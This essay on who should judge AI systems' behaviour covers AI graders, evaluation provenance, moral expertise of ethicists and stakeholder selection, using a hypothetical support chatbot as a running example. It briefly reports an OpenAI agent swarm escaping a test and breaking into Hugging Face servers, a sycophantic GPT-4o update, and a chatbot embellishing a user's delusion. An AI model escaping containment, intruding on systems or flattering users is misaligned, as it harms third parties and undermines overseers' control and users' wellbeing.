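|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi | 0.56 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.74 |

The two people had an agreement score of 0.80 before they discussed their differences, so the best grader came close to human consistency. A majority vote did not improve on it.

Agreement with the human verdicts varied widely between criteria, which the averages don't show. Gemini matched the human verdicts perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The graders were least reliable on whether a reply embellished a delusion, where the majority vote reached only 0.34. Reese and colleagues chose one such reply as a clear example of what they want to catch. A user in the test claimed magical powers and described green shadows trying to steal them, and the chatbot Llama suggested creating a protective barrier.

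Clinicians set the standard in this experiment, and two lay people decided how to interpret it. The engineers chose the grader and wrote its instructions, but the grader's developer had already shaped how it responds to such material. A rubric can also give wrong results when engineers use it in a new setting. One of the seven criteria penalises a reply that encourages the user to continue the conversation, because talking further about a delusion may strengthen it. On the support chatbot, the same criterion would penalise a reply that kept a suicidal woman talking until help arrived.

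*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that told a Qwen model to refuse dangerous requests supportively, with a self-help step and a referral to professional help. An AI grader then scored the replies for refusal, psychological grounding, outside referrals and relevance. The prompt raised the average score from about 72 to 92 out of 100. But the rubric rewarded several things the prompt had asked for, so much of the gain shows that the model followed its instructions. It is unclear whether people in distress would find the new replies better.

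To choose a grader, Barmina and colleagues compared three candidates' scores for 50 answers with those of two students, one in psychology, who had also reviewed the criteria, and one in business informatics. They picked a larger Qwen model, whose agreement with the two students had kappas of 0.57 and 0.61. They based the choice on agreement with people because a Qwen grader might favour a Qwen chatbot, and they do not claim that the grader is as reliable as a human. Fifty answers can identify the best of three candidates but are too few to rule out a modest bias.

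A more capable grader might not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues found in a study of 20 models that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own work and could increase it.

If the developer used the support chatbot's own model to grade replies, it could score the chatbot's reply above a better one written by a crisis counsellor. Using those scores as rewards would then train the chatbot to write more of what it already writes. Reese and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by choosing graders that had written none of the replies, but such graders can still have other known faults, including leniency and sensitivity to small changes in wording.

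Human graders are also inconsistent, and no team of counsellors could read a million replies. AI graders are easiest to justify for criteria on which they have been shown to agree with competent people, such as whether a reply contains a referral. For other criteria, clinicians need to mark a sample without seeing the AI grader's verdicts, and affected people, including young people, can check whether the automated measure captures what matters to them.

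### Can an employee deliver bad news?

An engineer who finds a serious fault still has to report it to the company that pays her. "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job," one of Boyd's participants said. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI was about whether three safety researchers had lost their jobs for speaking up.

OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but gave no further details.

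The researchers gave a different account. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

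The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to keep some information secret, since details of a break-in might help the next attacker. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged violation and decided the penalty, and it has not said publicly what the researchers shared. Even if it acted fairly, colleagues who talk to outside evaluators may now find it hard to tell which conversations could get them fired. In their letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

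Employees are therefore most credible as judges when written rules state what they may share and someone outside their line of management hears disputes. The 2020 hackathon report recommends whistleblower protection and a no-blame culture for much the same reason. Giving external assessors access to internal information can also make the public less dependent on employees' courage.

### Who built the test, and who ran it?

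When a company publishes a good score, readers need to know whether the company produced that score itself. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a public tool they built that shows who reported each result and which details are missing. Between February and April 2026, they interviewed twelve people who produce or use evaluations. Nearly all the technical evaluators cared about whether they could rerun a test, while all the policy staff wanted to know whether the model's developer or an independent party had reported the result.

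Reuel and colleagues then applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than the tool's 5 percent threshold. Such gaps can arise without cheating, because honest teams can use different settings, but they mean that a lone score deserves less trust than it usually gets. Safety benchmarks did better in one respect, since only 0.8 percent of their results came from developers alone, compared with 15.1 percent for benchmarks of AI agents.

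Developers also described their tests less completely than outside parties did. On 180 pairings that both had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic details needed to rerun the test, while the outside parties supplied 16.6 percent of them. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6 percent of all results, so readers of those results could not detect a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's, in which the experimenter cut off the models' output and counted the resulting empty answers as the models' failures.

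When evaluators disclose their relationship to the developer, readers can discount a score that a developer gave itself and see where a second opinion is missing. However, evaluators report this relationship themselves, and even a truthful "third party" label can mislead. An outside laboratory might test the support chatbot with a rubric the developer wrote and a grader the developer trained. To know whose moral judgement the score reflects, readers would also need to know who wrote the rubric and whose verdicts the team used to check the grader.

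## Do ethicists judge better than other people?

A developer that does not want its engineers to write the moral standard alone can hire an ethicist. How much that helps depends on the job it gives her, because someone can be good at one job and poor at another. As a judge, she would decide, for example, whether the support chatbot should alert a user's family against the user's wishes. As an analyst, she would set out the reasons on each side and check whether people's arguments are coherent, but leave the verdict to others. As a facilitator, she would help engineers, clinicians and users understand one another well enough to reach a decision.

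### Singer's case for moral experts

In the mid-twentieth century, several leading philosophers thought their training gave them no authority on how to live. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the general public lacks. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and cannot be true or false, which would mean there are no moral truths for an expert to know.

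Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, disagreed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Our society's moral code is neither perfect nor undisputed, so a good person sometimes has to work out what to do.
2. Working it out takes information, a way of combining that information with one's moral views, and care to avoid bias.
3. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well and has plenty of time will probably reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.
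4. So there can be moral experts.

In Singer's example, a person who wants to decide well whether to eat meat needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, and how a vegetarian diet affects human health and the world's food supply. She also has to guard against bias from her own liking for meat. Singer was answering Gilbert Ryle, who thought that an honest man is no kind of expert, because telling right from wrong involves caring about it and is not really knowledge. Singer replied that caring is not enough when values conflict. If a wealthy man overpays you, honesty requires you to return the money, but charity might require you to send it to famine relief.

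The argument makes moral expertise plausible, but it does not show that philosophers in particular have it. Anyone can have time and information. A crisis counsellor knows more about suicidal users than most philosophers do, and a developer can give anyone a month to think. Some of what the counsellor knows may also be hard to write down. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) bases its account of expertise partly on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't fully put into words.

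That leaves training in moral argument. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, gives examples of what it can do. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes. Yet most do not condemn someone who fails to save a child in a developing country at a similar cost. Singer thinks these beliefs conflict, but he grants that pointing this out only lets people choose which one to give up. Someone could avoid his conclusion by saying it isn't wrong to leave the child in the pond.

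An ethicist could do the same for a developer that promises its users both complete privacy and protection of their lives, by showing that it can't always keep both promises when a user is planning suicide. Her training helps her find the conflict and see what each way of resolving it would commit the developer to, but it is less clear that it helps her choose between them.

### Archard's objection

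Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, notes that philosophers sit on bioethics committees and regulatory bodies, which suggests that some people think they have moral expertise. He rejects four common reasons for doubting this expertise: that philosophers disagree sharply, that nobody has a clear way of identifying moral experts, that morality is not objective enough for expertise, and that ordinary people do not follow the experts' advice. Disagreement alone does seem a weak reason, since doctors disagree about difficult cases and patients still do better to ask a doctor than someone without medical training.

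Archard's own reason is that modern moral philosophers ultimately base even a developed theory on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers would reject a theory that implied torturing people for fun was fine, so they rely on the same source as everyone else.

This is a good reason to doubt that philosophers have private access to moral truth, but some people can still get further than others from the same starting point. Linguists, for example, depend on native speakers to tell them which sentences sound right. Linguists are no better at hearing whether a sentence sounds odd, but they know much more than most speakers about the rules behind those judgements. Archard similarly accepts that philosophers may have a limited expertise in fully developing a set of moral judgements. A philosopher may also use some common-sense precepts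 to criticise other common-sense precepts, as Singer does with the pond, and so improve on common sense while still relying on it.

Other philosophers defend a stronger view. Gordon (2014) rejects Archard's main argument in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*. *The Nature and Value of Bioethics Expertise* (2014) argues that bioethicists' moral views are more likely to be correct than other people's, all else being equal, but that this expertise is useful only in a fairly limited class of cases. All else is seldom equal when a bioethicist is compared with a counsellor who has worked with suicidal people for twenty years.

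### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Even if an ethicist is more likely to be right about when the support chatbot should alert a family, it does not follow that she should make the decision. A patient may refuse a treatment even if her doctor knows it is best. Archard appeals to autonomy and democracy to argue that philosophers should not even want other people to defer to them.

The democratic part of the objection is stronger for a chatbot with millions of users than for advice to one person. Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, uses Mireille Hildebrandt's comparison between technology and law. In a constitutional democracy, people take part in making the laws, can disobey them, and can contest them in court. They usually can't do any of this with a technical rule. If an ethicist decides that the chatbot will contact a relative whenever it estimates a high risk of suicide,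 a user can't vote on the rule, ignore it while using the chatbot, or appeal against it.

The objection applies equally to the engineers who would otherwise write the rule, since they have no mandate either, so it gives a developer no reason to leave ethicists out. But even a correct answer is a problem for the people who have to live under it if nobody had the authority to impose it. The developer therefore has a reason to look for a way of deciding that people could accept even when they think the decision is mistaken.

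### Do philosophers resist irrelevant influences?

Even without agreement on the right answers, researchers can check whether ethicists' verdicts change with something irrelevant, such as the order in which they read two cases.

Suppose 200 philosophers judge the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. Half read the switch case first, and half read the footbridge case first. If 45 in one group and 60 in the other say that the two acts are equally bad, the order probably influenced some of their judgments. Both groups read the same cases, so the difference cannot reflect anything morally important.

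Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) ran this kind of test on professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They regarded philosophers, with their long training, as a "best case" for the skilful use of principles. The test cases concerned harm as a means and as a side effect, harmful acts and harmful omissions, and the role of luck in blame. The order of the cases affected the verdicts of all three groups to a similar extent. It also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which suggests that some adjusted their principles to fit the verdicts they had just given.

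This counts against Singer's hope that familiarity with moral argument protects people from bias, at least for this bias. It does not show that philosophers' verdicts are wrong as often as other people's, since order can sway two groups equally even if one is right more often. A developer that asks ethicists to mark the chatbot's replies should present the replies in different orders and compare the results.

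### When people rate moral advice highly

Several experiments have tested whether people think AI models give better moral advice than humans, including one well-known ethicist. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations more highly than those written by humans, but the human writers were university undergraduates, so the comparison was not very demanding.

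Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column *The Ethicist*. In their second study, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

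Lay raters might miss mistakes that an expert would catch. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) therefore included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, along with business students and people recruited online. The study used 20 of Appiah's dilemmas, all published after the release of the GPT-4 model it tested, and gave the model one of his replies as a style example. When people rated pieces of advice one at a time for usefulness, GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they had to choose between the two, they chose GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. The ethics experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of them made these choices, too few to rule out a clear preference for either GPT-4 or Appiah.

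None of this shows whose advice was right, partly because ratings can reflect style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high ratings to how the models write. This could mislead an evaluator. Suppose raters give 6 points to advice that seems sound and 4 to advice they recognise as bad, but recognise only half of the bad advice. A blunt adviser who is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 will average (95 × 6 + 5 × 4) / 100 = 5.9, and a charming one who is wrong in 20 will average 5.8 before charm affects the ratings. If charm adds 0.3 points, the charming adviser will average 6.1, more than the blunt one, despite making twice as many mistakes.

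Ratings of advice can also depend on whether people know its source. In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups. In the group that saw only the dilemmas, 72.6 percent preferred to have a human adviser. In the group that saw both pieces of advice with their sources, 53.2 percent preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3 percent in the group that saw the advice without sources. Showing the sources apparently raised the preference for Appiah's advice by about seven percentage points.

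Another reason for caution about language models is that developers train them partly on human ratings. High marks for a model's moral advice may therefore show only that it has learned to please raters, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

The experiments are also weak evidence about ethicists in general. Appiah is one philosopher writing for newspaper readers, and nobody tested whether his advice was better than that of thoughtful people with no training in philosophy. But the experiments do undermine the common shortcut of choosing as judge whoever gives the advice people find most impressive.

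### Ethicists as writers of rubrics

*MoReBench* (2025) gave experts a job closer to the analyst's. Its 53 experts, who had training or professional experience in moral philosophy, wrote rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. About 64 percent of them had doctorates. In one dilemma, a friend had cooked an unappealing meal to show they cared. In another, an AI agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

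Each rubric listed at least 20 criteria for what good reasoning about the case should include or avoid. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed every rubric, and the research team then checked it. The full set contains 23,018 criteria.

A rubric could easily favour its author's preferred conclusion. To test for this, the researchers had one group of experts write high-quality arguments for one conclusion in each of 30 dilemmas, and another group write high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. A test of 30 cases could miss a small bias, but the result is encouraging. Experts who disagree about what to do can still recognise one another's arguments as good.

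In the same scoring, even the arguments that experts wrote to a high standard earned only a little over half of the maximum under other experts' rubrics. The essays were only about 500 words long, so the writers had to leave things out. They may also have disagreed with the other experts about what mattered.

The pool of experts was also fairly narrow. About 83 percent came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 74 percent were men, and none came from Africa. Two experts agreed well on whether a reply met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.75, but this measures only how consistently they applied the criteria. A reviewer with a similar education could easily overlook whatever the first expert missed.

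*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* tested how complete the rubrics were by asking AI models to write rubrics for the same dilemmas. An automated judge then checked how much of each expert's rubric the model's version covered. The table compares this coverage with the scores the models' ordinary answers received on the experts' rubrics.

| Model | Expert's rubric covered by the model's rubric (%) | Score of the model's ordinary answer (%) |
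|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models could evidently identify many considerations that their answers left out. Their rubrics also included points that the experts had missed. On 100 cases chosen because the experts' rubrics seemed to have the most to add, an average model's rubric contained about five points per case that the expert's lacked, and missed about two that the expert's included. The experts had also broken the benchmark's rule that criteria be general in 44 percent of the rubrics. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

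Some of these figures may overstate the models' performance. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique to each side, and its own rubrics had by far the most unique points. A separate similarity check also had to confirm each point, which limits any bias. The 81 percent for a very small Llama model might mean that small models encode a lot of knowledge about ethics, or that the automated judge accepted loose matches.

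A longer list of considerations isn't always a better analysis, either. If a model adds that the friend's kitchen may have been poorly equipped, someone has to remove that as irrelevant. Still, a developer that hires one ethicist to write its rubric should expect gaps, and can quickly find some of them by asking an AI model what's missing.

### Learning an ethicist's principles

Other researchers have tried to build ethicists' verdicts into a machine. MedEthEx, an early system by the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and colleagues, gave advice on medical dilemmas. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a medical ethicist considered a case, such as a patient who refuses treatment, and rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then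 said which response was right. The program searched for a rule that explained all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. The Andersons' later system, GenEth, also learned principles from ethicists' verdicts.

Suppose the ethicist rates accepting the patient's refusal +2 for autonomy and −1 for doing good, and rates trying again to persuade the patient −1 and +2. If she says the doctor should accept the refusal, the program learns that in such a case a gain of three points in autonomy outweighs a loss of three points in doing good. Other people can read this rule and dispute it, which is an advantage over just asking her. She may not have known she was following it.

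But if a second ethicist gives the same ratings and says that the doctor should try again, no rule based on the ratings can fit both verdicts. MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated what one ethicist would say. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons recommend keeping humans involved where people disagree about the ethics. The machine would then handle only the cases where people agree, and the choice of which ethicist trains it matters least in those cases.

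### A philosopher on an evaluation team

*What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation* (Brusseau, 2020) describes a more collaborative arrangement. A German manufacturer invited a team of philosophers, AI engineers and doctors, including Brusseau, to evaluate its medical device. The device analysed electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of impending heart disease. The manufacturer had no representative on the team, but the members were under a nondisclosure agreement.

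The doctors and philosophers contributed different things. A doctor explained that a test can catch everyone at risk and still wrongly alarm many healthy people. The team then had to ask how much needless anxiety and testing was acceptable for each person the test helped. The team also started from an ethical principle, solidarity, and asked whether the device would work for everyone. The training data came from a limited area and did not always record patients' race or gender, so the team discussed whether well-represented groups should wait to use the device until it had been checked for other groups.

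The evaluators tried the equipment themselves, which raised questions that a written description might not have. The device reported its result as either green or red. When the evaluators saw the colours, they wondered whether a patient with a green result would stop looking after himself, and whether one with a red result would give up activities he could safely enjoy. The company added a yellow result, but Brusseau is unsure whether this solved the problem.

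Brusseau reports several problems. When he illustrated Kant's idea of dignity with Kant's example of executing prisoners, as he does in class, the video call turned into an argument about capital punishment and wasted an hour. The team also changed its list of ethical principles several times and had to rebuild its analysis after each change. Later, it could not bring its discussion to an end. To finish, each member filled in a short rubric that linked every problem to one of four principles from European guidelines. This made the answers easy to compare, and the group soon agreed on a final list, though Brusseau admits that the process lost some nuance.

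Brusseau's account comes from one participant, and he had no second team without philosophers for comparison. He acknowledges that the manufacturer might have found some of the problems anyway, because it wants a device that works for as many patients as possible. He mentions no patients on the team, whose members had to imagine how a red light would feel to someone with a weak heart. He thinks the main value of such an evaluation is in making a company face questions it would not otherwise have asked, rather than in answering them.

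### Anthropic's dialogues with religious and philosophical thinkers

Anthropic has sought moral advice from a wider group. Its co-founder Christopher Olah began contacting religious thinkers in autumn 2025, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). The company met about 15 Christian thinkers in late March 2026. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that a late April meeting included participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Sikhism, Mormonism and the Greek Orthodox Church. By 19 May, the company had spoken to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

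Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) explains that the company does not want to align Claude with any one tradition. Anthropic wants to learn how good character forms, and hopes the conversations will inform Claude's constitution, its training and the choice of behaviours to evaluate, though it kept those decisions for itself.

Scholars can contribute hypotheses for engineers to test, whether or not their moral verdicts are better than anyone else's. For example, scholars of neuroscience and character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. This idea led Anthropic to give Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often called it just before consequential actions. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly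 on several internal tests. Anthropic was still trying to work out how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

Outsiders have a limited view of the rest. Anthropic required many participants to sign nondisclosure agreements covering its unpublished research and to keep key parts of many conversations confidential. A participant writing for AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies, attended under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to report what was said but not who said it. A company has obvious reasons to protect unpublished research, but outsiders cannot tell which advice it rejected unless it publishes what the participants advised and what it did in response.

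Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that people at his meeting were keen to listen but unclear about what to do with the information. He thought the company was sincere and rejected the charge of "ethics washing", or using a show of ethics to improve a company's reputation. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts it is worth trying to establish whether executives mean what they say. She would rather look at what companies do and the incentives their business creates. Her approach is more useful to the public, which can observe a company's conduct more easily than its motives.

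Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told Fortune that people often think of religion as a rule book (*Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong*, 2026). This fits religions based on scripture, chiefly the Abrahamic ones, better than traditions in which ritual and relationships matter more. A company that tries to extract moral principles from every religion may therefore favour some traditions and distort others. Anthropic's interest in how character forms, rather than in lists of rules, partly addresses this problem, but the company still has to turn what it learns into training and tests.

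The organiser of a dialogue also decides what people talk about. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, Anthropic used the meetings partly to raise the possibility that Claude is conscious, and some participants came away thinking the company was quite concerned with protecting Claude. The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, complains that Anthropic asked religious thinkers what Claude should become but not what its users should remain able to do. For example, a support chatbot might give a lonely user excellent advice every night and leave her less able to confide in her friends. Religious communities have long experience of forming people's habits and could have helped with that question if asked.

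### Which job suits an ethicist?

The evidence best supports hiring ethicists as analysts. They can show that two promises conflict, and the experts in *MoReBench* wrote rubrics that rewarded good arguments for opposite conclusions. Nobody has shown that ethicists' final verdicts are right more often than those of other informed people. An ethicist can reasonably have a vote on how the chatbot should behave, but a developer would need another reason to give her the deciding vote.

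A good analyst may also be bad at running a meeting. A response in Bioethics Today distinguishes the expertise needed to write academic papers from the expertise needed for a fruitful exchange with people outside the field. Brusseau seems to have acquired the second kind partly by making mistakes. A developer that wants a facilitator should look for someone who has done the job well before, because a philosophy degree is weak evidence of the ability to do it.

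An ethicist in any role needs the freedom to question the standard being applied. Alpsancar argues that companies tend to treat ethics as setting rules, following them and checking compliance, with little room for asking whether the rules are good. Suppose the support chatbot's rubric gives points for providing a crisis number but none for asking whether the user wants anyone told. An ethicist hired only to apply the rubric could score every reply correctly but would have no opportunity to object to that omission.

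## Which affected people should judge, and what do they notice?

A developer that wants affected people to judge its support chatbot can't recruit all of them, so it has to decide who counts as affected and whose view should weigh most. A woman who has been through a suicidal crisis would probably notice if the rubric gave no points for asking whether the user wants anyone told, while her mother, who learned of the crisis too late, might notice something else.

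### Three tests of who counts

Political philosophers face a similar problem when they ask who should be able to vote on a decision. A vote can't settle this question, because people would first have to agree on who may take part in it. One popular answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) traces the principle to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all".

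The principle is hard to apply because whom a decision affects can depend on what people decide. Suppose the developer has the budget to improve only the chatbot's Hindi or its replies to teenagers. Both groups have an interest in the choice, though only one will see a change. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) restates a solution he first proposed in 2007, to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This would include nearly everyone in the world, which he accepts as an ideal.

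Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that a principle which includes everyone provides no way to draw a boundary. Such a principle would not help a developer choose twenty people for a panel. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, suggests a narrower version for states, limited to the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to make. For decisions about the chatbot, a similar limit would include users, their relatives and the counsellors who receive its referrals, but not a stranger whom no realistic change to the chatbot would affect.

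Goodin does not think it matters if too many people take part. If people vote according to their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random, and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, in which a million unaffected people can also vote. Even if those million vote at random, the gap between the two sides will typically be on the order of 1,000 votes, the square root of a million. If all 1,000 affected people agreed, they would still lose by chance about 16 percent of the time.

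Prejudice would do more damage. If just 50.1 percent of the million unaffected voters disliked what the 1,000 affected people wanted, their majority of 2,000 would outvote the affected group even if it were unanimous. Lagerspetz worries about such votes, including those based on "nosy" preferences about how other people live. A national poll on how a chatbot should talk to gay teenagers would carry this risk.

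The all-subjected principle, by contrast, gives people a say in the decisions they have to obey. Lagerspetz gives the example of Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women had a right to mount the scaffold, they should also have a right to enter the legislature. A chatbot's user is subject to its rule about alerting relatives for as long as she uses it. Her mother doesn't have to obey anything, so this principle gives her no say, although a call at midnight could change her life. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* objects more generally that the all-subjected principle leaves out many of the effects that matter for self-government. Users are also less subject to a chatbot than to a state, since they can usually stop using it, unless their clinic offers nothing else.

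In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it. Her stake is how much the choice affects how well her life goes, so merely feeling strongly about suicide doesn't give someone extra power over decisions about it.

In a hypothetical vote, 30 people decide whether the chatbot should alert a relative without the user's consent. Five have been suicidal and vote against, while the other 25 vote in favour. With equal votes, the five lose by 25 to 5. If votes are weighted by stake and each of the five has eight times the stake of each of the others, they win by 40 to 25. This protects a minority with a lot to lose from a majority with little, which is one of the proposal's main attractions. But the five would lose if the ratio were four instead of eight, so whoever measures the stakes decides the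 result.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem about such votes. When people choose between options *x* and *y*, person *i*'s vote has the weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

Here Iᵢ(x) measures how well option *x* serves voter *i*'s interests, and f converts this into a value that gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that serves them best, each vote counts for exactly what that voter stands to gain, and the option with the highest total value wins. But somebody has to know these numbers before the vote, and anyone who knew them could find the winning option by adding them up, without a vote.

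One worry about weighted votes is that they would favour the rich. The chatbot's investors, for example, might lose millions if a stricter rule drove users away. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend proportional votes as a way of giving people control over their own lives. They reply that having more money at stake does not necessarily give someone a stronger interest, so an investor's loss need not outweigh a user's life.

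A developer doesn't have to count weighted votes to use the idea. Tanasoca, in *Proportionality in its place*, considers having people give more weight to those with more at stake in their own deliberation. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* adds that people can have a say through public argument, advocacy groups or legal claims as well as votes. The three tests give different results for the people around the support chatbot:

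| Group | Does the chatbot affect them? | Are they subject to its rules? | How much is at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in crisis | Yes | Yes | Possibly her life |
| Relatives | Yes | No | A great deal, if they could lose her |
| Clinicians who receive referrals | Yes, through their workload | Only if their employer makes them follow its referrals | Usually their working conditions |
| Other patients | Yes, if referrals lengthen the waiting list | Only if it also sorts their messages | Usually a delay, but more for someone else in crisis |

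*Who Should Decide?* (2024) concludes that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle suits every case. For choosing a panel, the size of a person's stake seems the most useful guide, because it puts users first without leaving out their relatives. Other things matter too, such as whose secret is involved. A daughter's secret belongs to her, even though her mother may have as much to lose as anyone.

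Some of the people with the most at stake can't take part. For people who can't act for themselves, Goodin suggests guardians who are close to them and able to see what is in their interests. A developer shouldn't ask a woman in the middle of a crisis to mark test cases, so people who have recovered from one would have to stand in for her. They are good guardians in many ways, but they all survived, and the chatbot may have to help people whose crises were different from theirs.

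### People behind the data

The table also leaves out people who shape a system without any direct relationship with it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) calls them secondary stakeholders. It draws on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and describes the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist and the well-intentioned practitioner as three types. It argues that meaningful participation requires people to be informed, then to consent, and then to have some power over the outcome.

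A woman who once described her suicidal thoughts in an online forum may have helped train a support chatbot without knowing it. She might think its replies are excellent and still object that nobody asked her before using her posts. A panel of users would probably not raise this objection, because they would mostly complain about the replies. Ajmani and colleagues mention a protest in which Reddit moderators made more than 8,000 forums private over the company's data deals with AI firms. People whose posts are used for training have a strong claim to help decide what data the developer uses, but a weaker claim to evaluate the chatbot's answers.

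### Users, respondents and the public

A developer can also recruit the wrong people by treating users, survey respondents and the public as the same group. Dai (2026) distinguishes the three in *Who is the public?*, an essay about a workshop on public feedback that she ran at the University of California, Berkeley.

Records of real conversations show how users behave, but not why they came to the chatbot or what happened to them afterwards. A record of the late-night conversation would not show whether the woman was safe the next morning. Researchers can ask about these things in a survey, but then they have to consider who agrees to answer. Dai reports that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that people at the workshop were unsure how this affects who takes part. People who report problems on their own initiative differ from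 both survey respondents and the users in conversation records.

Users and the general public can have opposite opinions of AI. One speaker at the workshop showed poll results in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. If a developer asked only its own users whether a support chatbot was a good idea, it would miss everyone who had decided against using one.

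The users of one service may also differ from users elsewhere. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine the models' ranking. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, found that 76.3 percent of prompts in the platform's conversations were in English, while English is the language of an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. The ranking may be a good guide to the preferences of those visitors, but not to those of users worldwide.

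The right group therefore depends on the question. A developer can learn from users how its chatbot behaves, but whether anyone should offer such a chatbot is a question for a broader sample of people. The developer should ask people who have received a standard notice at three in the morning how it felt.

### Why should their verdicts count?

Affected people may know things about the setting that engineers and ethicists don't. A user may know that a call to her family would put her in danger, and a counsellor may know that nobody answers the crisis line after midnight. This argument supports giving people authority only over what they know. Someone who has been suicidal does not learn from that experience whether a reward signal caused a bad reply or whether a drug is dangerous.

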